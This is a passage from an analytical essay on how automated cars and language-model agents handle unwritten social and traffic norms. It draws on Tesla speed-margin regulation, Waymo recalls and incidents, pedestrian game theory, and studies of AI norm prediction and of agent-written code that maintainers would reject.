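(1 − *p*)(36 + 100*p*)

because the compliant cars don't vary among themselves but sit 10 km/h below the rest.

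| Share of cars keeping to the limit | Average speed (km/h) | Standard deviation (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 59.0 | 6.4 |
| 32% | 56.8 | 6.8 |
| 64% | 53.6 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 51.0 | 3.5 |

The spread of speeds widens until about a third of the cars comply, returns to its starting level when 64% comply, and then shrinks quickly. If the same cars had matched the traffic at 60 km/h, the spread would have narrowed from the beginning, but the average speed would have stayed 10 km/h over the limit.

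Average speed matters because faster crashes do more harm. ETSC has estimated that lowering the average by 1 km/h on all EU roads would save around 2,000 lives a year. In the example, that drop requires only 10% of cars to comply, though this slightly widens the spread of speeds. Which effect is larger depends on the road. The example also assumes that nobody reacts, which makes compliance look worse. On a single-lane street, drivers behind a compliant car have to slow down too, which lowers the average further and starts to narrow the spread sooner.

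For now, the effect on traffic as a whole is tiny either way, because only around 6,500 Teslas in Finland, or 0.24% of the country's cars, can run the system. The argument is mostly about the risk to one car and the drivers who come up behind it. That risk is real on a fast road, but the argument is much less convincing in a 30 zone, where the people most at risk from the car's speed are pedestrians.

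At the UN meeting, the carmakers' association OICA wanted the driver to decide, arguing that only the driver could deal with misread signs, poor infrastructure and the flow of traffic. ETSC replied that nothing justifies setting a speed above the limit and that systems should enforce the limit they detect, but it would accept an override with the accelerator pedal. This is a sensible compromise, because the car then speeds only while the driver presses the pedal, whereas a stored margin still applies when the driver is thinking about something else. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the option that the researcher's findings favoured, and the working party adopted it, noting that Norway and ETSC disagreed. Three years later, France was among the countries concerned about speeding Teslas.

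Tesla has also compared its cars' speed with that of the traffic around them. It drew 708 random samples from European test drives. In each sample, the software had raised the car's maximum speed above the detected limit, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle was ahead or behind. Excluding slow traffic left 680 samples. The Tesla was at or below the median speed of surrounding vehicles in 98% of these and slightly above it in the other 12 samples.

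The car seems to follow speeding drivers rather than lead them. Part of this result is unavoidable, because a car can't go faster than the vehicle ahead in its lane for long. The analysis also doesn't separate misread speed limits from correctly read ones. Tesla concludes that the function corrects wrong limits, but a car that joined a line of speeding drivers would produce the same figures.

Tesla acknowledges a related weakness in its broader safety statistics. They don't control for weather, time of day or traffic density, and drivers may switch the system on mainly when driving is easy. Stan reports that experts who examined the methodology for Reuters found no evidence in the study for Tesla's claim that the system saves lives.

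### Ten per cent over the wrong limit

The dispute about margins presupposes that the car identifies the speed limit correctly. In July 2026 a Belgian road-safety group, Johanna.be, drove a Tesla Model 3 for about 400 km over three days with Speed Offset at zero and Contextual Max Speed off. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* reports that in Brussels the car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches with a 30 km/h limit, and its top speed on those 16 averaged 44 km/h. On roughly 90% of the tested stretches it displayed a limit that was too high. Sometimes the screen briefly showed the 30 sign before going back to 50.

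The group tested one car with one software version on roads it had selected, so these percentages don't measure how often Teslas speed overall. It also found that the car generally yielded to pedestrians and cyclists. But the test shows that the November change can't solve the whole problem, because the 10% margin applies to the detected limit. A car that mistakes a 30 zone for a 50 zone may go up to 55, which is 83% over the real limit.

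Speed limits that change with the time of day cause similar trouble. In a 100-day Australian test (University of Queensland, 2026), supervisors had to intervene more than 90% of the time where the limit applied only at certain hours, as in school zones. In one case, the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, long after the children had gone home.

These mistakes also interfere with learning local customs. If a car has the limit recorded as 50 in a 30 zone, it will classify drivers doing 40 as cautious when they are speeding.

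### What a responsible driver changes

In its notice on the approval, RDW says that FSD is not self-driving and that "the driver remains responsible and must always remain in control". InsideEVs reports that Tesla defends Speed Offset on the same ground, arguing that the car does the driving but the human can take over at any time.

Human supervision makes the regulator's decision easier in one respect. Approving a function that lets the car exceed the speed limit by a set margin doesn't legalise speeding, since the limit stays the same and the police can still fine the driver. Traficom points out that people can already drive any car over the limit, including on cruise control. A human supervisor can also supply local knowledge that the software lacks. Someone who lives on the street knows whether the drivers behind are impatient or just close, and can reduce the margin outside a school.

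That reasoning works best for Speed Offset, because the driver chooses the number. With Contextual Max Speed, the driver turns on the function and the software sets the speed, but the driver is still responsible for it. The driver can brake, but only after noticing that the car is going too fast. In Brussels, a driver who checked the screen would usually have seen the wrong speed limit.

The other difficulty is keeping drivers attentive. In a June letter to transport ministers, ETSC (2026) warned that drivers pay less attention the more capable such a system appears. It cited the US National Transportation Safety Board, which in March had linked such overreliance to two fatal crashes. Tesla's cameras monitor the driver's eyes, and ETSC accepts that monitoring can reduce inattention but sees no evidence yet that it eliminates the problem. Traficom is also concerned that a driver whose hands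 are off the wheel has to take hold of it before making any correction, possibly while it is turning.

Assigning legal responsibility also doesn't ensure that the people who bear the risk share the benefit. Tesla can offer a car that feels more natural to drive, and the driver gets home sooner but may have to pay a fine. Pedestrians are exposed to the higher speed and gain nothing from it. The Estonian argument settles who is to blame after a crash, but not whether the function makes a crash more likely.

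### Tesla's rolling stops

American regulators had already rejected the driver's responsibility as an excuse for a different custom, the rolling stop. From 2020, a test version of FSD could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Tesla allowed this only if the driver had enabled the function, every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had a clear enough view and detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

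After meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 and disabled the function with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused.

Many of the experts in Suryana and colleagues' study might have defended this kind of conditional departure. Rolling through an empty junction is common, and Tesla's conditions excluded the most obvious dangers. NHTSA still treated the rolling stop as a safety defect, because entering without stopping may increase the risk of a crash. The conditions also depended on what the cameras detected, and a full stop gives the car and the person supervising it another second or two to notice a child the software has missed.

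The recall over rolling stops is hard to reconcile with how regulators treat speeding. American Teslas can still exceed the limit, in driving modes with names from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". One possible reason is that speeding is a matter of degree, while a car either stops or doesn't. Another is habit, since carmakers have for decades sold cruise control that can be set above the limit. Neither reason shows that speeding is safer than rolling slowly through an empty junction, and at many speeds it clearly isn't.

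NHTSA may yet become stricter about speed in particular places. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that in October 2026 the agency was reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones, and that it put the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The claim is only an allegation, but Tesla couldn't answer it by pointing to a speed margin set by the customer, because taxi customers don't choose the speed.

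### Britain and California without a driver to blame

In a 2018 consultation, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public directly about three kinds of breach. They wanted to know whether developers should ever program an automated vehicle to

- mount the pavement, for instance to avoid a collision or let an emergency vehicle pass
- exceed the speed limit within the tolerance that the police currently allow
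- edge through pedestrians, so that somebody who doesn't move faces some chance of injury.

Under the usual guidance, police act on speeding from 10% plus 2 mph over the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. This margin is close to the German one, but it guides enforcement and doesn't entitle drivers to the extra speed. If developers programmed cars to use all of it, they would be treating an allowance for human error as a target speed.

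The crossing game shows why edging through pedestrians is the hardest of the three. If people know that a car will always stop for them, their best choice is always to walk, and on a busy street the car may never get through. A human driver who creeps forward makes progress partly because pedestrians can't be sure the driver will stop. To copy this, a company would have to decide in advance, and in writing, how much risk of injury to impose on someone who stands still, which few human drivers have ever had to quantify.

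Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it travels with "an acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. The Act doesn't list permitted breaches. Ministers must also issue a statement of safety principles, which aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". An acceptably low risk isn't zero, so the Act could leave room for a car that mounts the kerb to let an ambulance pass, but a car designed to speed every day would be much harder to defend.

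The comparison with careful drivers also gives local custom only limited support. If the Act had chosen typical drivers as the standard, a company could have pointed out that most people speed on some roads. "Careful and competent" describes how people ought to drive, so it is closer to an injunctive norm than a descriptive one. A custom such as letting a car out of a side street could meet this standard, but not just because it is common. How much room companies get to follow local custom will depend on the wording of the principles. The government called for evidence on them in 2025 and planned to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027.

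The Act also gives the person in the driver's seat immunity from prosecution for most driving offences while an authorised vehicle is driving itself. The company behind the vehicle faces regulatory sanctions instead. A firm that wanted its cars to follow an illegal custom would itself have to justify this to the regulator. It couldn't let drivers choose how far their cars depart from the rules and leave them to answer for their choices.

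California has made a similar change for traffic stops. Police there long had no good way to deal with offences by driverless cars, because traffic tickets are made out to drivers. Since July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has let officers issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which is not a fine. The notice also goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants the permits that driverless cars need and can restrict or suspend them.

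Such notices could make following illegal customs much riskier for a fleet than for a person. A commuter who rolls through the same stop sign every morning may never get a ticket, and any ticket would concern one driver on one day. Notices to a company accumulate in one place, and ten for the same manoeuvre would suggest that its software is designed to do it. However, officers still have discretion, and if they ignore a harmless local habit in human drivers, they may also ignore it in driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles would then receive no notices about it.

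## What goes wrong when a machine misreads a norm

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles used its power over permits to bar Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. Several of them had driven into roadworks, and one had tried to get past a line of police cars. Those mistakes involved cones, signs and police orders, which drivers must obey by law. A car that misreads an informal norm usually attracts less attention. It stops where others expected it to go, or takes a turn that someone else thought was theirs, and unless it hits something, nobody files a report. The public record of such mistakes is therefore patchy, and often only the company that wrote the software can know why one happened.

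### A stop that looks like an offer

For *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars, Waymo's and Tesla's among them. Enthusiasts had filmed the drives from inside the cars. The researchers went through the sequences closely instead of counting events, and found that the cars had particular trouble with yielding, both in deciding when to give way and in recognising when somebody was giving way to them. University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) recounts one case:

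1. A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street. There is no pedestrian crossing, but they want to get to the other side.
2. A driverless car approaches and slows down. The two adults wave it on.
3. The car stops right next to them anyway, and stays there for 11 seconds.
4. The family starts to cross.
5. The car moves off again, and they jump back onto the pavement. A passenger apologises to them through the open window and blames the self-driving car.

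The car missed an explicit signal, the wave, and then gave an implicit one that it didn't keep to. When it stopped after being waved on, the family took it to be insisting that they go first, and after 11 seconds they accepted. The software may only have been waiting to see whether the people near the kerb would move, and may have restarted because they hadn't.

That last part is conjecture. Brown's explanation, that the car doesn't understand the signals, fits the footage, but the footage can't show what the software computed. The second mistake seems worse than the first. A car that can't interpret a wave could still be safe if, once it stopped, it stayed put until the people had either crossed or walked away. This would cause some long standoffs with people who are only chatting at the kerb.

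People who film their rides are more likely to post the memorable ones, so the 18 hours can't show how often such things happen. The companies have also changed their software many times since. Brown's group still considers the problem worth working on. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown explains that drivers show their intentions by going slowly at some moments and quickly at others, and that computers struggle with this. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) says people can use movement to make and accept offers, show urgency, make requests and display preferences.

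The same article, under its original headline, describes how a driverless car seems to stop dead by default when it meets a problem. That is hard to fault when the problem is an unidentified object in the road. But when people are watching the car to decide what to do themselves, a stop always influences their decision.

Stopping also causes more trouble when a whole fleet does it at once. During a power cut in California, Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area over the peak hours. In more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to fetch the remaining vehicles. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it the next day in most areas. Californian law requires drivers to treat a junction with failed traffic lights as an all-way stop, but when there is a queue on every side, they settle much of the order by edging forward and waving.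 That may explain some of the stops, but not all of them had to do with crossing junctions, so the total is a poor measure of how well the cars handled the negotiation.

### Cars struck from behind

A driver who expects the car in front to go may hit it when it doesn't. Three crash reports filed with NHTSA illustrate this.

- In San Francisco in February 2026, a Waymo waiting to turn left moved forward when the light turned green, then stopped to yield to oncoming traffic. The car behind, which had also been stationary, drove into it and caused a minor injury.
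- In the same city in November 2025, an SUV hit a Waymo that had stopped at a stop sign shortly before midnight, according to its report to NHTSA.
- At a freeway entrance where a light lets in one car at a time, a Waymo at the front of the queue had slowed for a red light just past the stop line. It was moving forward on the next green when the car behind struck it, as the company told NHTSA. A test driver was on board.

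In the first case, the driver behind may have taken the initial movement as a decision to turn. A car's movement is usually a better guide to what it will do next than a flash of its headlights, but a car moving at walking pace can still stop within a metre or two. In the second case, the driver behind may have expected the Waymo to roll through the sign. But none of the reports records what the driver behind expected, and they would read the same if that driver had been looking at a phone, so the link to a misread norm is a guess.

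Even if most crashes involving automated cars were rear-end crashes, that would not show that timid driving causes them. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a given distance, and in 30 of them they are hit from behind. Over the same distance, automated cars are also hit from behind 30 times, but have only 15 other crashes instead of 70. The share of rear-end crashes rises from 30% to 67%, although their number is the same. To show that timid driving is the cause, researchers would need to compare the number of rear-end crashes per mile with that for human drivers on the same streets, preferably split by whether the car in front had a reason to stop that the driver behind could see.

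### Missing a police officer's order

In a traffic break, police open a gap in freeway traffic. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars join the freeway, turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. The traffic behind them slows or stops, and a crew ahead of them can clear debris or deal with a crash.

On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding traffic on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area while officers cleared debris. A driverless Waymo came up to the stopped cars, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and paused. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that one of the patrol cars swerved into the gap and the Waymo returned to the stopped lane. The Waymo had also driven briefly onto the shoulder, according to Rivers in *Waymo Issues Two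 Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The officers had no contact with the company and improvised the block.

A police order binds drivers regardless of local custom, so this case didn't involve an informal norm. Hogan had never heard of this manoeuvre before moving to California and found the first one confusing, but stayed behind the patrol car because an officer swerving with lights on plainly didn't want to be passed. A newcomer can often recognise an order without having learned the local practice.

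We can only guess how the software interpreted the scene. It may have treated the patrol cars as ordinary obstructions with free road beyond them. At the Athens junction described earlier, drivers did well to use the gap beside a blocked car, and usually delayed nobody. Doing the same beside a police car is dangerous here because officers have cleared the road ahead so that people can walk on it. The two gaps may look much alike on camera, but they differ in why the vehicle in front isn't moving.

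### Lost sight of the officer

One of the two recalls Waymo filed on 19 November covers junctions where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the car's view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). By the company's account, the car read the directions correctly at first, and the fault was in failing to retain them.

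An officer directing traffic gives an instruction in a second or two and expects drivers to remember it, even if a bus then passes between them, whereas a traffic light displays its instruction the whole time. Software that decides afresh from what its sensors currently detect may lose the instruction when the officer disappears from view. The obvious design is to keep the last order in force until the officer changes it or the car has good evidence that the officer has left. Waiting too long delays the car by a few seconds and perhaps makes an irritated officer wave again, while going too early can cause a crash, so the car should strongly favour waiting.

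Two other crash reports describe similar scenes, though either may be unrelated to the recall. In Los Angeles in January 2026, a Waymo with a green light slowed to yield to a uniformed officer standing partly in the road and was then in a collision with an SUV, according to NHTSA. In Austin in May, the company reported to NHTSA, another Waymo stopped where police were directing traffic, went ahead once the cross traffic had cleared, and collided with a car coming from the side. Stopping and then going once the cross traffic has cleared is right at an ordinary stop sign, but a clear road isn't permission to go when an officer is directing traffic.

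Hogan raises the harder question of what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. An officer's wave is an order that overrides the light, but a helpful stranger's is only an opinion that the way is clear. The car therefore has to interpret an ambiguous hand signal and also work out whether the person is entitled to give it.

On 6 November, the day of the traffic break, Waymo finished updating its software for junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Because the update was for junctions, what happened on the freeway doesn't show that the update failed.

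### Roadworks, where no norm was at stake

In most of the incidents that led to California's freeway order, the cars drove into places that cones and signs had closed, and neither customs nor gestures were involved.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained why its cars had driven into roadworks. In April, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where work was going on. The software had failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. By the end of June, Waymo had updated the software in every affected car to recognise roadworks better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car down when it might be in roadworks.

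The fix wasn't sufficient. Rivers counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department's spokesperson said it had concluded that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones despite the earlier corrections. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction. The second November recall covers closed lanes, and its only remedy for now is to keep all 4,488 driverless vehicles off freeways.

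These incidents show that cars in a fleet can all make the same mistake, since seven Waymos drove between the cones on the same day. They aren't evidence that machines can't learn unwritten rules, because the rule was written on a sign.

### Copying too much

By 2025, complaints about timid driverless cars were familiar, and Waymo responded by making its cars more "confidently assertive", as a manager put it to The Wall Street Journal that year. The manager said the company needed to do this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. This is reasonable, because a car that waits for a gap nobody will leave holds up everyone behind it, and a driver who hesitates is hard to predict.

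People who rode in Waymos or met them on the street reported that a car that had stopped for a pedestrian would now start to roll before the person had finished crossing. Most human drivers do this. It saves a second or so, and a car at walking pace can easily stop again. But the pedestrian bears all of the risk, gains nothing and may feel hurried. Someone who turns back for a dropped glove is also likely to assume that a stopped car will stay stopped, as the family at the kerb did.

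In September 2025, police in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. They pulled it over, found nobody in the driver's seat and couldn't write a ticket. Any link between the turn and that year's new driving style is a guess. A missed sign or an outdated map would explain the turn at least as well, and a company that wants its cars to pull away briskly has no obvious reason to want illegal U-turns.

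The cause of the rolling starts is fairly clear, because Waymo chose that style deliberately, but the cause of the U-turn isn't. Neither case shows that a network picked up a bad habit from recordings of human drivers, although that is the failure one would expect from imitation learning.

### Stopping where everyone stops

Parking is a better example of a custom that Waymo's cars may share with local drivers. The Washington Post reported that Waymo's San Francisco fleet, then about 300 cars, received 589 parking tickets in 2024 and about $65,000 in fines. The company said a car may stop briefly in a loading zone to let a passenger out when the alternatives are a congested main road or a spot far from their destination.

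Taxi and delivery drivers would give the same reason. Whether that makes illegal stopping an informal norm depends on what the people around them expect. A driver stuck behind a taxi for ten seconds while someone gets out with a suitcase probably expects the stop, and would want the same tolerance when riding in a taxi. A cyclist who has to swerve out of a blocked bicycle lane may see it differently. No custom covers a car that blocks the street sweepers, which was one of the reasons for the tickets.

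Tickets are weak evidence on this point. They show where an officer was and that the city objects, but not how many other vehicles stopped in the same place that day or how people felt about going round them. To find that out, someone would have to watch a few busy kerbs and record who stops, for how long, and who honks.

The fines are unlikely to have much effect either. They come to about $217 per car for the year, or 60 cents a day. For a taxi company, fines this small are closer to a charge for using the kerb, even when they are regular. A change to the formal rule, such as marking out enough places where taxis may stop, would remove the conflict.

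### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and stay stopped until it turns them off or folds in the stop arm on its side. From September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. The cause the company gives in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is nearly the opposite of the bolder driving style.

Waymo's software has a courtesy feature that keeps its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 the company changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and, to clear the way, drive past it while children were getting off.

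NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013* describes a Waymo, with no human supervisor on board, that stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it. The car turned right to avoid the bus's corner, turned left in front of it, and continued down the road along the bus's left side. It passed the extended crossing arm, near students who were getting off, and then the extended stop arm.

Described as a rulebook, Waymo's software ranked "don't obstruct priority vehicles" above "stay stopped for the bus", and the fix reversed that order. Waymo installed the fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

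The violations continued, which casts doubt on what would otherwise be a rare case of an established cause with a matching fix. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents date from after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's explanation can account for only part of the problem. Either the new ranking didn't always take effect, or something else was also wrong.

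Education Week (2026) reports that some of the security videos also show human drivers passing the buses. The cars could conceivably have picked up the behaviour from people, but nothing in Waymo's account supports this. If they had, they would clearly have mistaken a common violation for a norm. School districts in Austin and Atlanta reported the cars to the police, who issued citations, and few parents would defend passing a bus while children are getting off. Waymo's own safety board decided to recall the software even after considering how often human drivers do this.

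### Carrying habits to the wrong place

In February 2025, Tesla released its city-street driving software to some owners in China, where a driver still had to supervise it. Owners soon reported fines because the cars drove in bus and bicycle lanes, crossed solid lines and sometimes ran red lights. One owner reportedly got seven tickets on a single drive. Chinese cities enforce many of these rules with cameras, so a mistake that would go unnoticed in much of America can lead to a fine within the hour.

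A month earlier, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that China wouldn't let the company take its driving videos out of the country, and that the American government wouldn't let it train the software in China. Tesla had therefore used simulation and publicly available videos of Chinese streets. Musk said the bus lanes, which cars may use only at certain hours, were one of the hardest things to get right.

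That makes a shortage of local data the most likely cause, but the tickets could reflect either of two faults. In California, drivers must move into the bicycle lane at the edge of the road before turning right. Software that learned this from American recordings might do the same in China, much as a Pittsburgh driver might try a quick left turn in Ohio. Alternatively, the software might simply fail to recognise Chinese bicycle lanes. Both faults would lead to the same fine, but an engineer could tell them apart by checking whether the cars entered bicycle lanes mainly before right turns.

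The rules were also formal, and a car that breaks a written rule in view of a camera produces a dated record, usually with a photograph. If the car also merged too early, or left gaps that every local driver would fill, owners might have noticed that it drove like a foreigner without being able to say why.

### Exploiting a car that always yields

Problems can also arise when people judge a car correctly and take advantage of it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse who yields at a crossing when the car is automated. The model implies that pedestrians can step out with impunity because such a car avoids risk.

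Britain's law commissions faced the same difficulty over edging through pedestrians. When a crash carried a very large penalty, the crossing game required people to be 97% sure that a driver would yield before crossing. Few people can be that sure of a stranger at the wheel. A self-driving car that stops 999 times out of 1,000 easily meets that standard, so people have less reason to wait for a safer car.

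How much this slows the car down depends on how many people are about. Suppose pedestrians arrive at a crossing at random, *λ* per second on average, and each steps out at once. The car yields to all of them and needs *t* seconds in which nobody steps out. Its average wait is then

(e^*λt* − 1)/*λ* − *t*

For a car that needs six clear seconds, this gives:

| Pedestrians per minute | Average wait |
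|---|---|
| 6 | 2 seconds |
| 20 | 13 seconds |
| 40 | 74 seconds |
| 60 | 6.6 minutes |

With ten times as many pedestrians, the wait is about 180 times as long. Real pedestrians bunch together, which leaves longer gaps, and many would let a car through out of courtesy. Still, it is plausible that the wait grows much faster than the number of pedestrians. A car that always waits for a gap loses almost no time on a quiet street but may hardly move outside a busy railway station.

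Millard-Ball sees benefits in this as well as drawbacks. If cars can't force their way through, walking becomes more pleasant, and he suggests that automated vehicles could help to shift cities towards neighbourhoods built around pedestrians. The vehicles would also be slow in town, which might put people off buying or hailing them. Whether pedestrians are exploiting the cars depends partly on who has the right of way. A pedestrian who steps onto a marked crossing in front of a Waymo is claiming a legal right that human drivers often deny.

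The model is theoretical, and good measurements of whether people step out more often in front of driverless cars are hard to find. The clearest real examples are cruder. In 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilise a driverless taxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. A human driver would have got out, removed the cone and probably rebuked them, and an empty car can't deter people with the prospect of that informal sanction.

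One remedy is to make the car less predictable or more insistent, as Waymo has partly done with its bolder driving style. This works only to the extent that people believe the car might not stop, and a company can't easily encourage that belief while advertising how safe its cars are. Where crowds cross all day, traffic lights are less objectionable because they give cars a turn that pedestrians also recognise, without making anyone feel threatened.

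### What the crash rates leave out

Waymo claims that, over the miles its cars have driven without anyone at the wheel, they have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These are the company's own figures, but the differences are too large to dismiss, and the incidents should be judged against them. If hesitating at junctions regularly got people hurt, an 82% reduction would be difficult to achieve. Most passengers are probably much safer in one of these cars, even if it sometimes annoys the driver behind.

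The figures are much less informative about rare situations. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November led to a collision, so they don't affect the crash rate, but they could still have been dangerous. Even if each incursion had a 24% chance of causing a crash, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no crashes in 11. The true risk is surely lower because, as Hogan points out, the cars are good at avoiding things they detect. But 11 incidents without a crash can't establish that, especially since several of the cars drove into the same closure. The people at risk also included road workers on foot, who are hardly represented in an average over ordinary trips.

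The citations for passing school buses are also hard to interpret. According to NHTSA, Waymo's fleet was covering roughly two million miles a week in late 2025, so the 12 known citations over seven weeks amount to about one per 1.2 million miles. But nearly all of those miles involved no school bus with its lights flashing, so a more useful measure would be violations per bus encountered, compared with the same rate for human drivers in Austin and Atlanta. Misread waves and misjudged merges should also be counted per encounter, but most of them don't appear in crash reports or police records.

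## Language-model agents and unwritten rules off the road

Many office assistants are now language-model agents, programs built on a model that developers have trained on huge amounts of text and given tools such as a code editor, an email account or a payment system. Their work is full of unwritten rules about how much code to change at once, whom to copy into an email, and when "no, thank you" means yes. A driver who misreads a wave usually finds out within seconds, but an agent that pays an invoice in a way the finance team dislikes may not find out for months.

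### What is different about an office

On the road, the best reason to follow an illegal custom is that a driver who obeys the law may crash into someone following the custom. This reason mostly doesn't apply to office work. An agent that fills in a form everyone else skips wastes some time, but it won't cause a crash. Strict rule-following therefore does less harm in an office than on the road, so an office agent needs a stronger reason than a driver does to depart from a written rule.

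An agent can also usually ask, which a driver can't. Suppose it is 90% sure that a software project wants new tests in a separate file, and that a wrong guess would lead to two hours of rework. Guessing then leads to 12 minutes of rework on average, while a question takes two minutes of a colleague's time, so the agent should ask. If it is 99% sure, the expected rework is just over a minute, and the agent should go ahead. But an agent that asks 40 such questions a day takes 80 minutes of other people's time, and they will soon stop giving careful answers.

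The answers may also be poor. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes people's sense of what is appropriate as something like a habit, which guides them even when they are distracted. Colleagues who follow a custom this way may sincerely deny having one, like the long-standing residents who can't explain how their own junction works.

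Written records make up for some of this. A software project keeps its past changes, often with reviewers' comments, and an agent usually has time to read a few hundred of them before it acts. The changes show what people do, and the comments show what somebody objected to, which footage of a junction rarely shows. These records are incomplete, though, because people settle many things aloud and write down only the result.

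A language-model agent gets fewer reactions to learn from than a car on the road does. The car in the stop-sign example needed ten stops and an estimate of how readily local drivers honk. A colleague who finds an agent's email curt may just reply more coolly or not at all. The agent may also begin each conversation with no memory of what it learned in the last one, unless someone has stored it.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

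Language models do extremely well when researchers ask them directly about everyday norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) used 555 scenarios to measure how close each model and each human participant came to the average human rating of how appropriate an everyday act was in a given setting. In the first of two studies, GPT-4.5 came closer than every participant. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 closer than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 closer than 96.0%.

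Part of that lead arises because one person's rating reflects their own tastes as well as the norm, while averaging over many people cancels the tastes out. Someone who finds whistling unbearable will rate it far from the average even if they understand the norm. Still, a model that lands closer to the average than nearly everyone has learned a lot about what people approve of, and it learned this from text rather than from people's reactions to its own behavior.

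This differs from the methods used in cars, which mostly learn what drivers *do*. People write constantly about what annoys them, so text is a good source on injunctive norms. In an office, though, one average per scenario doesn't show what a particular team accepts, which may include whistling all day. The models' errors were also systematic and similar to one another, so if a company has one model check another's judgement, both may make the same mistake.

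### When a refusal is an offer

Norms that differ between cultures are harder. *Taarof* is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers and refusals that they don't mean literally. A shopkeeper may insist that a customer needn't pay. People decline a gift before accepting it, offer others their place in a queue, and hesitate to take money owed to them. Someone near their own front door may invite an acquaintance in purely out of politeness.

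*We Politely Insist* (2025) turned such customs into 450 role-play scenarios, which native speakers checked. Each scenario gives a place, two roles, and what the other person says or does, and the model has to respond. In the shop, the right response is to insist on paying. Where taarof was expected, five models got between 34% and 42% of the scenarios right, compared with 82% for native speakers. The models did much better where taarof was out of place, but a literal reply is correct in those scenarios anyway.

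The models were polite throughout, but many replies that broke the Persian norm still scored as polite on an ordinary measure of politeness. This is because a reply like "Thank you, how generous!" is courteous in English, even though it is very rude in the shop.

Two further results suggest that the problem was not simply ignorance. The models scored higher when the scenarios were in Persian instead of English, although the custom was the same, so they had some knowledge that they didn't apply in English. Training one model, Llama 3, on pairs of better and worse replies raised its accuracy from 37% to 80%, about the level of a native speaker. All five models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better without special training.

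A headlight flash is ambiguous in much the same way as the shopkeeper's refusal of payment, but the driver can't ask again to check what was meant. The customer can, by insisting on paying. Insisting when the offer is sincere causes only a moment of mild awkwardness, while accepting an insincere offer means walking out with goods the shopkeeper expected to be paid for. The customer should therefore insist once, even if the offer is probably genuine, and the reply will usually show whether it was.

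### Customs in someone else's code

An agent that writes code has to notice customs while focusing on its coding task. Anyone can read an open-source project's code and propose changes, but the project's *maintainers* decide which changes to merge (accept into the project). Automated tests can check whether a change works, but not whether it is too sprawling or solves the problem in a way that nobody on the project would.

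In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real software problems with automatic grading. The maintainers said whether they would accept each change and, if not, whether the main reason was that it didn't work, broke other code or was of poor quality. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic grading. This estimate is adjusted for how often maintainers reject good work, which METR measured by having them review human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

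Only the quality complaints could be about customs, and some of those will have been about code that any project would reject. Each agent also had only one attempt. A human newcomer would have read the maintainer's comments and tried again, which is how most people learn a project's customs.

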